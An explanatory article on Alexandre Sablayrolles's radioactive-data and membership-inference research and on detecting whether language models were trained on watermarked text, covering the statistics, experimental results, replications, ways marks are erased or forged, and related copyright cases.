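# Alexandre Sablayrolles's radioactive data and watermarking methods as tools for AI provenance

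## The two provenance questions and Sablayrolles's work on them

Provenance means where something came from, and in artificial intelligence it covers two separate questions. Training-data provenance concerns which data a developer trained a model on, and content provenance concerns which system or person produced an image, a text or a recording. Many methods for answering either question plant a hidden signal in advance and later use a statistical test to detect it.

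A photographer who has put several thousand pictures online may suspect that a company trained an image classifier on them without asking. Any trace of that training would be in the company's model, so she needs a test that takes a model as its input. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a product review has the text but may not know which model to examine, so he needs a test that takes text as its input.

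The two questions do overlap when someone trains a new model on another company's watermarked text. Some AI companies add a watermark, a hidden signal that the holder of a secret key can detect, to the text their models generate. Training on that text can leave a faint trace of the watermark in the new model, and a tool for content provenance then also provides evidence about training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The word "radioactive" in the title comes from earlier work by the computer scientist Alexandre Sablayrolles, who has published on both questions.

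### Sablayrolles's career and credits

Sablayrolles did his doctoral research at Facebook AI Research and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The *Activity Report 2019* of THOTH, his computer vision team at Inria, lists him as "Facebook CIFRE, PhD Student"; under the French CIFRE scheme, a company employs a doctoral student whom a public laboratory helps to supervise. The bibliography *Alexandre Sablayrolles* runs from 2017 to 2025 and shows a steady interest in what models retain of their training data. It includes a 2018 study of memorisation in image networks, the 2019 and 2020 papers on detecting training data, and Opacus, a 2021 software library for training models with formal privacy guarantees.

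From 2023, the same list includes several model papers from the French company Mistral AI: Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Pixtral, then Magistral and Voxtral in the summer of 2025. He appears to still be there. Mistral AI's contributor lists for 2026 include his name in March for *Voxtral TTS* (Bounhar, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), in July for *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), and in October for *Timestral*, a report on forecasting models (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026). These lists don't include job titles, so they show that he contributes to the company's work but little about his role.

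Sablayrolles's role in the provenance methods varies by paper. He was first author of *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020), which introduced training data that its owner alters imperceptibly so that a model trained on it carries a detectable mark. He co-wrote *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, a 2022 conference paper on hiding a mark in an image so that its owner can recognise it later. He did not co-write the 2024 paper on language models. Its joint first authors, Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, credit Sablayrolles and his 2020 co-authors with coining the term "radioactivity". Sablayrolles was one of Sander's doctoral advisers before that paper, and ML Anthology's *Sablayrolles, Alexandre* lists joint work by the two on private training from 2023.

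No public statement by Sablayrolles on copyright, provenance or AI regulation has surfaced, so his views can only be inferred from his papers, which are technical and have several authors. The closest they come to a position is a remark in *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) that knowing whether a developer used a given image matters for protecting both the privacy and the intellectual property attached to data.

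### What a tester can see

How much a tester can learn about a model's training depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can run the model and inspect its internals, which are the weights of an image classifier or the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With black-box access, the tester sees only what the model returns, which is prediction scores in the image work and generated text in the language-model work. The photographer will normally have black-box access, unless the company has published the model's weights.

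With the least informative kind of black-box access, the tester sees only the classifier's decision, such as "truck" or "boat". With fuller access, the tester sees a score for every class. Sablayrolles and colleagues studied an intermediate case in 2019, in which the tester knows the model's loss on the correct label. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, it is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

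### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given unmarked example was in its training data. Most researchers call the person doing this an attacker because the technique can expose private records, but a photographer who suspects that a model was trained on their pictures would run the same test.

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a picture suggests that the picture was among them. Sablayrolles and colleagues asked what the best possible version of this test would be. They assumed that each example in a pool enters the training set with some fixed probability λ. They also assumed that training, which is partly random, produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the total loss over the training set and T is a "temperature" that sets how random training is. The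 attacker knows the model and one example, z, and wants the probability that z was in the training set.

Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison: how likely are these exact parameters if z was in the training set, and how likely are they if it was not, with every other example held the same? The losses on the other examples appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is a score,

$$s = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

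where ℓ(θ, z) is this model's loss on z, and τ(z) is roughly the loss that z would typically get from models trained without it. The parameters enter the score only through the loss on z. Someone who can read every weight in the network therefore has no advantage, in this idealised setting, over someone who can only query the loss. To get a probability, the attacker adds the prior log-odds to the score and passes the sum through the logistic function. (Strictly, the attacker also averages over the unknown remainder of the training set.) Suppose T is 1, the prior odds are even, and a picture that would typically have a loss of 2.0 has a loss of 0.5 in the suspect model. The score is 1.5 and the probability of membership comes to 82%. Had the loss been exactly 2.0, the probability would have stayed at 50% and the attacker would have learned nothing.

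The threshold τ(z) matters as much as the loss. Almost any competent classifier will have a low loss on a plain photograph of a lemon on a white table, whether or not it was trained on that photograph. Nobody can compute τ(z) exactly for a real network, so Sablayrolles and colleagues tried two approximations: a single threshold for all images, and a separate threshold for each image, estimated by training 30 further models on different subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the single threshold was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. Using separate thresholds raised accuracy only slightly, to 77.6%, despite the 30 extra models.

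They then moved to ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained networks on half of it and tested how well the attack could tell the halves apart. With no data augmentation, the single-threshold attack was right about 90% of the time. Augmentation means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which makes it harder for a network to memorise any one version. With the strongest augmentation they tried, accuracy fell to 68% on one network and 64% on another.

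The claim that an attacker needs only the loss has held up reasonably well. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) relies on it to justify studying only black-box attacks, which it describes as nearly as effective as white-box ones. But the theorem concerns an ideal test with a known threshold. In a small experiment with logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, the most accurate attack used the model's parameters (57.0% against 54.4% for the single threshold, with 400 images). It used them to estimate how much lower each image's loss was than under a model trained on other data, which is the comparison the theorem requires.

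### Why the 2020 paper looked for stronger evidence

A year later, Sablayrolles argued that tests like his own could not serve as evidence. He and his colleagues called them passive techniques, because the owner of the data does nothing to it beforehand, and objected that they are likely to confuse datasets with the same underlying statistics. For example, suppose two photographers cover the same football season from the same touchline, and a company trains a model on only one set of pictures. The model may well do better than expected on both sets, which would lead the second photographer to wrongly accuse the company of using hers.

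The second complaint in the 2020 paper is that membership inference gives a verdict without a level of statistical significance. If the errors of the 68% accurate ImageNet attack fell evenly on the used and unused halves of the collection, it would label about 32 of every 100 unused pictures as training data. The share may be higher, because Sablayrolles and colleagues had noticed in the logistic regression experiment that a high loss fairly reliably indicates an unused picture, while a low loss is compatible with either answer. That would make it easier to clear the company than to show that it used the pictures.

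The photographer could test a thousand pictures instead of one, and a test that is right 68% of the time would then give a very clear average. She would still have to compare it with the average that the same pictures would get from a model trained without them. Researchers can produce such a model because they control the training. She would need the rest of the company's data and its training recipe, and even a rough substitute means training several models, which the 2020 paper also lists as a drawback of the method. For text, Sander and colleagues add that membership inference works on specific passages, so a chatbot's owner who suspects a rival of training on the chatbot's output would have to keep everything it had ever written.

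Others share this objection. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which builds on the 2019 theorem, cites a position paper titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

### P-values and Fisher's method

The 2020 paper used a standard statistical test. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the developer did not train the model on the marked data. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if that assumption is true. Sablayrolles and colleagues aimed for p-values well below 0.1%, so that fewer than one in a thousand models trained without the marked data would produce a result that strong.

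People often misread a p-value of 0.001 as a 99.9% probability that the developer used the data. That probability also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test, how often a model trained on the data would produce such a result, and how many models the owner tested. An owner who tests 5,000 models that were not trained on the data should expect about five of them to reach 0.001 by chance.

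To compute a p-value, the tester must know how the test behaves on models that were not trained on the data in question. Membership inference doesn't provide this information, but radioactive data does. The owner shifts the marked images in a secret, randomly chosen direction, so a model that wasn't trained on them would align with that direction only by chance. The owner can use geometry to calculate how large a chance alignment is likely to be, without training other models for comparison.

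A dataset with many classes of image allows many such tests, one for each class, and each may be weak. To pool them, Sablayrolles and colleagues used a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1925. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that −2 times its natural logarithm has a known distribution, the chi-squared with two degrees of freedom. Adding up k independent tests gives

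$$Z = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability that a variable with this distribution comes out at least as large as the observed Z.

Ten tests that each give p = 0.05 are strong evidence together, though any one of them alone would persuade hardly anybody. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so each test contributes 5.99 and Z is 59.9. With 20 degrees of freedom, Z would average about 20 by chance, and the probability of a value of 59.9 or more is about 7 in a million. Multiplying the ten p-values would give one in ten trillion, which greatly overstates the evidence because it ignores all the other combinations of results with an equally small product. The method does not create evidence where there is none, since ten tests that each give p = 0.5 combine to 0.84.

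All of this requires the tests to be independent when the model was not trained on the data. Ten membership tests on ten pictures by the same photographer would not be independent, because whatever makes one of her pictures easy for a classifier, such as her lighting or favourite subjects, probably makes the others easy too. The 2020 method makes its tests independent by drawing a separate random direction for each class.

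## Marking an image dataset to show that a model was trained on it

Sablayrolles's 2020 method leaves a mark in the weight vectors of an image classifier's last layer. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, which serve as coordinates in a space with several hundred dimensions. The last layer holds one weight vector for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the features.

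### How the mark gets into a model

For each class, the owner draws a random direction u, called the carrier, in the feature space. Suppose the owner could edit features directly and added a little of u to the features of every truck picture. Training builds the truck vector largely from weighted sums of those features, so the vector would also pick up some of u. Anyone who knows u could later check whether the vector is aligned with u.

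Real owners can edit only pixels. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore took a network φ that they had already trained and searched, for each image x, for a small change δ to its pixels. If Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is the resulting change in the features, the search minimises

$$-\,u \cdot \Delta \;+\; \lambda_1 \lVert \delta \rVert \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The first term of the loss rewards moving the features along the carrier. The second penalises changes to the pixels, and the third penalises large changes to the features, so that a picture of a truck still has the features of a truck. A hard cap also limits how much any pixel can change. The search averages the loss over many crops, because whoever trains on the picture will probably crop it at random. The marked images differ from the originals by about 2 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, which is very hard to see.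 The labels stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the marking.

The carrier helps a network classify images because all the marked trucks share it and no other class does, so the network tends to learn it. An ordinary invisible watermark does not help with classification and would not survive training. Consistent with this, Sablayrolles and colleagues detected the mark more strongly in classes that the network had trouble classifying.

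Someone else then trains a new network φₜ on the pictures normally. Its feature space need not match that of the marking network, now written φ₀, so the owner has to align the two, which requires white-box access to φₜ. The owner runs a set of unmarked images through both networks and uses linear regression to find a matrix M such that φ₀(x) ≈ Mφₜ(x). With M, the owner can express φₜ's weight vectors in the marking network's coordinates and compare each one with the carrier for its class.

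### Why the p-value is exact

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the weight vector w and the carrier u. If the developer never used the marked data, u is a random direction that has nothing to do with w. Rotate the coordinates so that w points along the first axis, and the cosine is simply the first coordinate of u. The d squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/d, whatever w happens to be. The full distribution is also known:

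$$P(\cos \ge \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - I_{\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)\right] \quad \text{for } \tau \ge 0$$

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. (The formula printed in the 2020 paper is the probability that the squared cosine falls below τ², which is a different quantity.)

With 512 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.044, so a cosine of 0.1 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Its p-value of about 0.012 is weak evidence. But Fisher's method can combine the evidence from several classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. If ten classes each had a cosine of 0.1, the combined p-value would be roughly one in ten billion.

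The calculation requires no assumptions about the developer's architecture, data or training recipe, because all the randomness comes from the owner's random draw. As a check, Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the test on two public models that had not been trained on marked data and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither of them significant.

### Results on ImageNet and Places205

In the main experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, or about 12,800 images, and trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch. The test for the mark gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Marking changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points, the same as the variation between repeated training runs. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the p-value for other set-ups, so −3 means a p-value of one in a thousand.

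| Model tested | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 | below −150 |
| DenseNet-121 | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 | below −150 |
| VGG-16 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 | −106.6 |
| Student distilled from a marked ResNet-18 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −13.6 | −34.2 | −137.4 |
| ResNet-18 trained on Places205 | – | – | – | −3.3 | −8.1 |

The mark carries over to architectures that the owner did not use for marking, even though the feature spaces have to be matched afterwards, but it is weaker in some than in others. With 1% of the images marked, VGG-16 gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is much weaker evidence than the headline figure. Detection also depends on how the developer crops the training images. When Sablayrolles and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on central crops instead of random ones, they could not detect the mark at 1%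 (p = 0.22). They suggest that random crops reinforce the carrier by presenting it in many forms.

Places205 is a collection of photographs of scenes. To mark its images, Sablayrolles and his colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, which contains a different kind of picture, and they needed to mark 10% of the data to get a p-value below 0.001. A dataset owner who knows little about the developer's other data is probably closer to this case than to the ImageNet one.

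Accuracy dropped more when Sablayrolles and his colleagues kept ResNet-18's features fixed and retrained only the last layer. With 1% of the images marked, the p-value fell to 10⁻³⁸ and accuracy dropped by 0.24 points. With 10% marked, accuracy dropped by about one point.

With black-box access, the dataset's owner cannot see the model's weight vectors. Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed comparing the model's loss on marked pictures with its loss on the unmarked originals. If its loss is lower on the marked versions, the model probably trained on them. This test worked only when about 20% of the training data was marked. Alternatively, the owner can use distillation, training a student model to imitate the suspect model's scores and then running the white-box test on the student. Distillation worked with 2% of the data marked, but it requires the suspect model's full list of class scores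 and a great many queries.

### The 2022 replication

Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated the experiments on smaller datasets. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10, 30 and 50 of its 100 classes. Each cell below gives the result with 10% of images marked, then with 20%. The white-box columns give the logarithm of the p-value. The black-box column gives the difference in loss, where any value above zero counts as detection.

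| Classes | Images per class | Original white-box test | White-box test with marked images | Black-box loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | −2.8 / −1.8 | −9.6 / −12.1 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| 10 | 500 | −0.5 / −0.2 | −0.4 / −0.9 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| 30 | 500 | −0.4 / −0.3 | −3.2 / −9.2 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| 50 | 500 | −1.6 / −5.8 | −21.3 / −26.2 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 500 | −4.9 / −9.6 | −72.1 / −102.2 | 0.28 / 0.47 |

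Tekgul and Asokan counted p-values below 0.05 (−1.3 in the table) as detection, and even by that standard the original test failed on the 10-class and 30-class subsets. Sablayrolles and colleagues had aimed for p-values well below 0.001, which only three of the ten runs achieved. Detection was probably weak partly because Fisher's method has only ten results to combine when a dataset has ten classes. The marks also reduced accuracy more here, by up to about 4 points.

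Their improved test aligns the two feature spaces using marked pictures instead of unmarked ones. It succeeded in every case where the original test had failed, except on the smallest dataset. However, the p-value is exact only if everything else in the test is independent of the carrier, and a matrix M fitted to marked pictures depends on the carrier because those pictures contain it. Tekgul and Asokan tried the improved test on three independently trained clean models and got no false alarms, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.54, but three models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

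The black-box test succeeded on every dataset, including those where the white-box test failed, but it gives no p-value. Nobody knows how often a model that was not trained on the marked data would produce a loss difference of 0.02, so that result gives the owner little more than a suspicion. Tekgul and Asokan recommend running the black-box test first and using the white-box test to support it.

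Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, found a way to get a p-value from black-box access. The owner generates secret keys, each pairing an image of random noise with a randomly chosen label. The owner then subtly alters about 0.1% of the dataset so that a model trained on it tends to give each noise image its assigned label. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset can match a key only by chance. If there are 1,000 classes and the model returns its ten best guesses, that chance is 1% per key, and three matches out of ten keys would have a p-value of about 0.0001. Bouaziz and colleagues detected training on ImageNet with high confidence, though with less when the developer's architecture or training recipe differed from the owner's.

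### How the mark can disappear

Sablayrolles and colleagues called their method a proof of concept and said that it resists only "blind" changes, such as a different architecture. They thought a developer who analysed the feature space would probably find the marking direction. Huang, Gong and Reiter later reported in *Mendata* (2023) that a data curator can purify marked images so that tracing fails but the trained model remains accurate.

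A developer can also erase the mark unintentionally. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined radioactive data with adversarial training, a common defence in which the developer trains on slightly perturbed images to make the model harder to fool. The black-box score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.202 to 0.003. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single picture can influence the model, weakened the mark much less, with the score falling to 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.284 to 0.091 on a dataset of handwritten digits. Szyller and Asokan attribute this to many marked pictures pushing the model in the same direction, so that limiting each one does not remove their combined effect. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use the pictures.

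Most rival methods have similar problems. In *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of auditing a dataset against 17 attacks that hide the dataset's use and five that fake it, and concluded that none of the nine was robust enough. Radioactive data was not among them, so the result is only indirect evidence about the 2020 method. But Sablayrolles and colleagues had already conceded the point about determined developers, and nothing in the benchmark suggests they were too pessimistic. In *DWBench*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 25 methods of marking image datasets and found them unstable when only a small share of the data was marked. Results also worsened, sometimes with more false positives, when several owners had marked their data.

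### False claims

A false positive caused by chance is rare, and the p-value measures how rare. A dishonest owner is harder to guard against, because someone who can read a model's weights could choose a carrier afterwards that points exactly along one of its weight vectors. The cosine between them would be 1 and the p-value practically zero, even if the developer had never used that person's images. The test is therefore valid only if the owner fixed the carrier before the model existed.

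Timestamps help with this. An owner could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the carriers, the marking network and the marked pictures with a trusted third party before publishing anything. *FIT-Print* (2025), which is about the related problem of proving who owns a model, notes that registering evidence with a timestamp blocks claims invented later. It also notes that a cheat can still register evidence that will match many models, including future ones.

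A dishonest owner could use the same trick here by registering the direction that separates trucks from other things as the truck carrier. Any competent classifier has to learn roughly that direction, so the owner could then "detect" the data in almost every good classifier. An early registration date would not expose this, so the owner would also have to show that the carrier was random, for instance by generating it from a public lottery number drawn after the owner had committed to the procedure.

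*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes randomness of this kind a general requirement. It accepts three sound forms of proof: marked training data, recovering a substantial amount of training data from the model, and randomly chosen "canaries". To use a canary, the owner writes, say, 1,000 interchangeable pieces of fake data, publishes one at random and keeps the rest secret. If the model responds more strongly to the published piece than to any of the other 999, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a thousand.

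Shao and colleagues showed how badly auditing can fail without such safeguards. In their forgery tests, an attacker slightly altered pictures that a developer had never used. Before the changes, one auditing method examined all of the pictures and correctly found no evidence of use. Afterward, it falsely indicated that the developer had used them, and in several tests it did so after examining only 0.13% of them.

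### Copyright and consent

The photographer who suspects a company of using her pictures first faces a problem of timing, because she must mark them before the company collects them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of ways to protect images, that an owner controls a picture only until its release. Uploading marked versions now would not affect copies that developers already hold.

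She may also have too few pictures. Five thousand would make up about 0.4% of ImageNet, less than the smallest share in the 2020 experiments. Image generators often train on billions of pictures, and in a set of one billion her share would be 0.0005%. The 2020 test also depends on a classifier's weight vectors, which an image generator doesn't have. Shao and colleagues describe auditing for generators as largely undeveloped. One existing method does leave a mark in generators. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers further trained the generator Stable Diffusion on 783 marked portraits. The test identified the model every time, but the quality of the model's images was much worse.

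Claimants in copyright cases have used simpler means to show that a model was trained on their work. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, Stability AI accepted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures. Getty still dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The artists in the American case *Andersen v. Stability AI* could point to a public index of the images the company had used. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court relied on the memorised song lyrics that ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. A mark would be most useful when the developer discloses nothing and the model never reproduces the work recognisably.

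As Zhang and colleagues note, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, providers list the main datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. The photographer might learn from this that a developer had scraped the site that hosts her pictures. She would not learn whether the developer had used her pictures or respected her reservation, which a mark could in principle reveal.

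Some legislators have proposed shifting the burden of proof to AI developers. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI provider used a protected work if some indication makes this plausible, unless the provider proves otherwise. A 2025 draft report in the European Parliament proposed a presumption against developers who fail to meet transparency obligations. Under a rule like the French one, weaker evidence, such as a positive black-box result without a p-value, might be enough to trigger the presumption.

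Even a tiny p-value would leave legal questions open. It would be evidence that the marked pictures influenced the model, but the developer may have bought a licence from an agency. The mark can also pass from a teacher model to its student through distillation, so a company could end up with a marked model without ever having copied the pictures. The owner would then need other evidence to show who had copied them.

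The method is better suited to checking consent when whoever tests the model also controls the data. In *Using 'radioactive data' to detect if a dataset was used for training*, Sablayrolles, Douze and Jégou suggested marking data before it enters a large organisation's systems and then testing the resulting models. For example, a hospital could mark the scans of patients who had not agreed to the use of their data for AI training, then check its own classifiers for the mark. It would have white-box access to them and could make sure that its engineers did nothing to remove the mark, but it would need enough marked scans for the test to work.

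## Detecting that a language model was trained on watermarked text

A chatbot's owner may already be watermarking its output so that people can recognise it later. The owner can use the same watermark to test whether someone else trained a model on that output, whereas the owner of an image dataset has to mark the dataset specifically for this purpose.

### How a text watermark works

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. A text watermark replaces some of that randomness with a rule that depends on a secret key. The software combines the key with the last few tokens, called the watermark window, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. Anyone who holds the key can repeat the calculation on any text.

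In the green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green" tokens for that window. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of each green token before converting the scores into probabilities. With δ = 3, each green token becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the rest, so a combined 25% chance for the green tokens rises to 87%. The watermark has far less effect where the model is nearly certain of a token that isn't green. A combined 0.25% chance for the green tokens, for example, would rise only to about 5%. The watermark is therefore much weaker in predictable text, such as a list of the planets, than in an essay.

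The green list changes with every window, so the watermark does not favour any one word throughout a text. To test a text, the key holder computes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. A 100-token passage written without the key should contain about 25 green tokens, give or take four or five.

The Gumbel-max method, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed, uses no lists. The key and the window give every token v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

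$$R_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

where pᵥ is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose "reduce" has a probability of 0.6 and "cut" has 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The values come to 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "cut". Averaged over all possible keys, each token still comes up with exactly its original probability, which is why this kind of watermark need not lower the quality of a text. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text, a sum that averages 1 per token when the writer did not use the key.

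### Why the trace survives training

A language model can learn a text watermark from its training data because the watermark changes which token comes next, and that is what the model is trained to predict. Suppose the key makes "protect" green (favored) after "help to", but not "preserve". The teacher model will write "help to protect" unusually often, and a student model trained to imitate it will learn to give "protect" a higher probability there, even if the student's developer doesn't know about the watermark. Ordinary image watermarks don't survive training because they don't help a classifier with its task.

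However, the green list for one window is unrelated to the green list for another, so the student learns many separate associations and no general knowledge of the key. After a window that did not appear in its training data, it is no more likely than any other model to produce a green token. An ordinary watermark detector run on the student's answers therefore mixes a few informative positions with many uninformative ones. When only a small share of the training data was watermarked, Sander and colleagues found it hard to get a p-value below even 0.1 this way.

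One remedy is to score far more text. Suppose 25% of tokens would be green by chance, and the tester scores 225,000 tokens and finds that 25.5% are green. That is 1,125 more than expected. The standard deviation of the count is √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 205, so the excess is about 5.5 standard deviations and the p-value is roughly 2 in 100 million. In a single 100-token answer, the average excess would be half a token.

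### Alice, Bob and the four kinds of access

Sander and colleagues describe a scenario in which Alice runs a chatbot that watermarks its text, and Bob fine-tunes his own language model, meaning that he trains an existing model further. Alice suspects that some of his training text came from her chatbot. Her test depends on whether she has white-box or black-box access to Bob's model and whether she knows which texts he used. She might know if Bob used an account in his own name and she kept everything her chatbot wrote for him. More often, he will have used other accounts to hide his identity, and she will have to generate new watermarked text of a similar kind, which will share many windows with his training text.

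With white-box access, Alice runs her own watermarked text through Bob's model and records the most likely next token at each position, instead of having the model generate text. She then checks whether each predicted token is on the green list for the preceding window. This tests the model on the contexts in which it would have learned to favor green-list tokens if it was trained on her text.

With black-box access, she can only send prompts and collect answers. She chooses prompts that resemble Bob's likely training data, and she scores a token only if its window appears often in her chatbot's text. In a test with known texts and 1% watermarked data, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens.

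In the main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a two-token window and a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. The watermark had no significant effect on the fine-tuned model's performance. The table gives the p-values they obtained.

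| Does Alice have Bob's training texts? | White-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked |
| No | below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked | below 10⁻⁵ with 10% watermarked |

The bottom row matters more. If Alice has the texts and white-box access, membership inference can also give very strong evidence, and she hardly needs a watermark. Without the texts, she can't use membership inference. A partial record helps a good deal. With white-box access and 5% of the data watermarked, the p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ when Bob had used 5% of the text Alice tested with.

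In the black-box test, Sander and colleagues had to generate about 1.5 million tokens from the student model to obtain 600,000 they could score, which implies on the order of ten thousand queries.

### How the test can accuse a clean model

Scoring so many tokens can make the p-value invalid, which is rarely a problem in ordinary watermark detection. The p-value is valid only if each token is a separate piece of evidence. If Bob's model often writes "it is important to note" and "note" happens to be green after "important to", the test would count a thousand repetitions of the phrase as a thousand pieces of evidence. Scoring each combination of window and token only once avoids this.

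Removing repeated combinations is not enough, because Alice's prompts are themselves watermarked. Language models often repeat phrases from their prompts, so a clean model can copy Alice's green tokens. When Sander and colleagues removed only the repeated combinations, clean models had an average black-box p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have led Alice to accuse an innocent developer with apparent certainty.

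They therefore added another rule to skip any window that has already appeared in the text the model is reading. With this de-duplication, clean models had average p-values of 0.46 with white-box access and 0.42 with black-box access, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Anyone who presents such a test as evidence should be able to show similar results for clean models, because a faulty test can also produce a tiny p-value.

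### What strengthens or weakens the trace

Training on watermarked text is much easier to detect when the watermark window is short. In an experiment where all the training text was watermarked, Sander and colleagues got black-box p-values of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. Short windows recur more often, so the student model has more chances to learn which tokens the watermark favors after each one, and the tester has more chances to observe that preference.

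More aggressive training also leaves a stronger trace. Multiplying the learning rate by ten lowered the white-box p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸, whereas fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters raised it to 10⁻¹¹.

Alice may not know what kind of text Bob took. When Bob had trained his model on English text, prompts in other languages gave much weaker results, in one case a p-value of only about 0.008. But Alice can test several languages and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did with classes of images.

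Bob can also try to remove the trace by fine-tuning the model again on text written by people. Sander and colleagues tested this on a student model first fine-tuned on data that was 10% watermarked. The base-10 logarithm of the white-box p-value rose from −15 to −8, which means the p-value grew ten million times larger but was still strong evidence.

### Stronger tests in 2026

Companies now often train small models on the step-by-step reasoning of larger ones. Researchers at Meta tested watermarks in this setting in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Their Gumbel-max watermark switches at random between two keys, because a single key would always produce the same answer to the same prompt. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on about 2,350 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The student's score on a standard set of school problems rose from 64.5% to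 79.9%, and the watermark test gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

That p-value comes from the easiest of Alice's four situations. The testers had white-box access and ran the student model on the same texts it had trained on. They also gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible, because a watermark has more influence there. Without the weighting, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴, but the difference is meaningless in practice because, at such levels, a mistake in the set-up is far more likely than a coincidence.

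*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case of black-box access and unknown texts. Sander and Fernandez, two of the researchers, had led the 2024 work, and the new results reflect badly on it. The team trained 1,200 student models across 24 base models for each window length. They set the threshold so that a test would wrongly flag one clean model in a thousand.

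| Watermark window | 2024 test | Watermark Basins test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 29% detected | 79% detected |
| Three tokens | 1.3% detected | 45% detected |

The new method compares directions of parameter change instead of counting green tokens. It assumes that watermarked text pushes a student's parameters in a direction specific to the key, in addition to the direction that any text on the same subject would push them. The tester can't see the student's parameters, so she uses a small model of her own, called the probe. She collects the student's answers to about 1,900 prompts and calculates how the probe's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely. Then she repeats the calculation for each of 1,000 keys, using text from the teacher watermarked with that key. One is the real key, and the other 999 are decoys that the teacher has never used in its service.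 After removing the directions that clean models have in common, she ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the student's.

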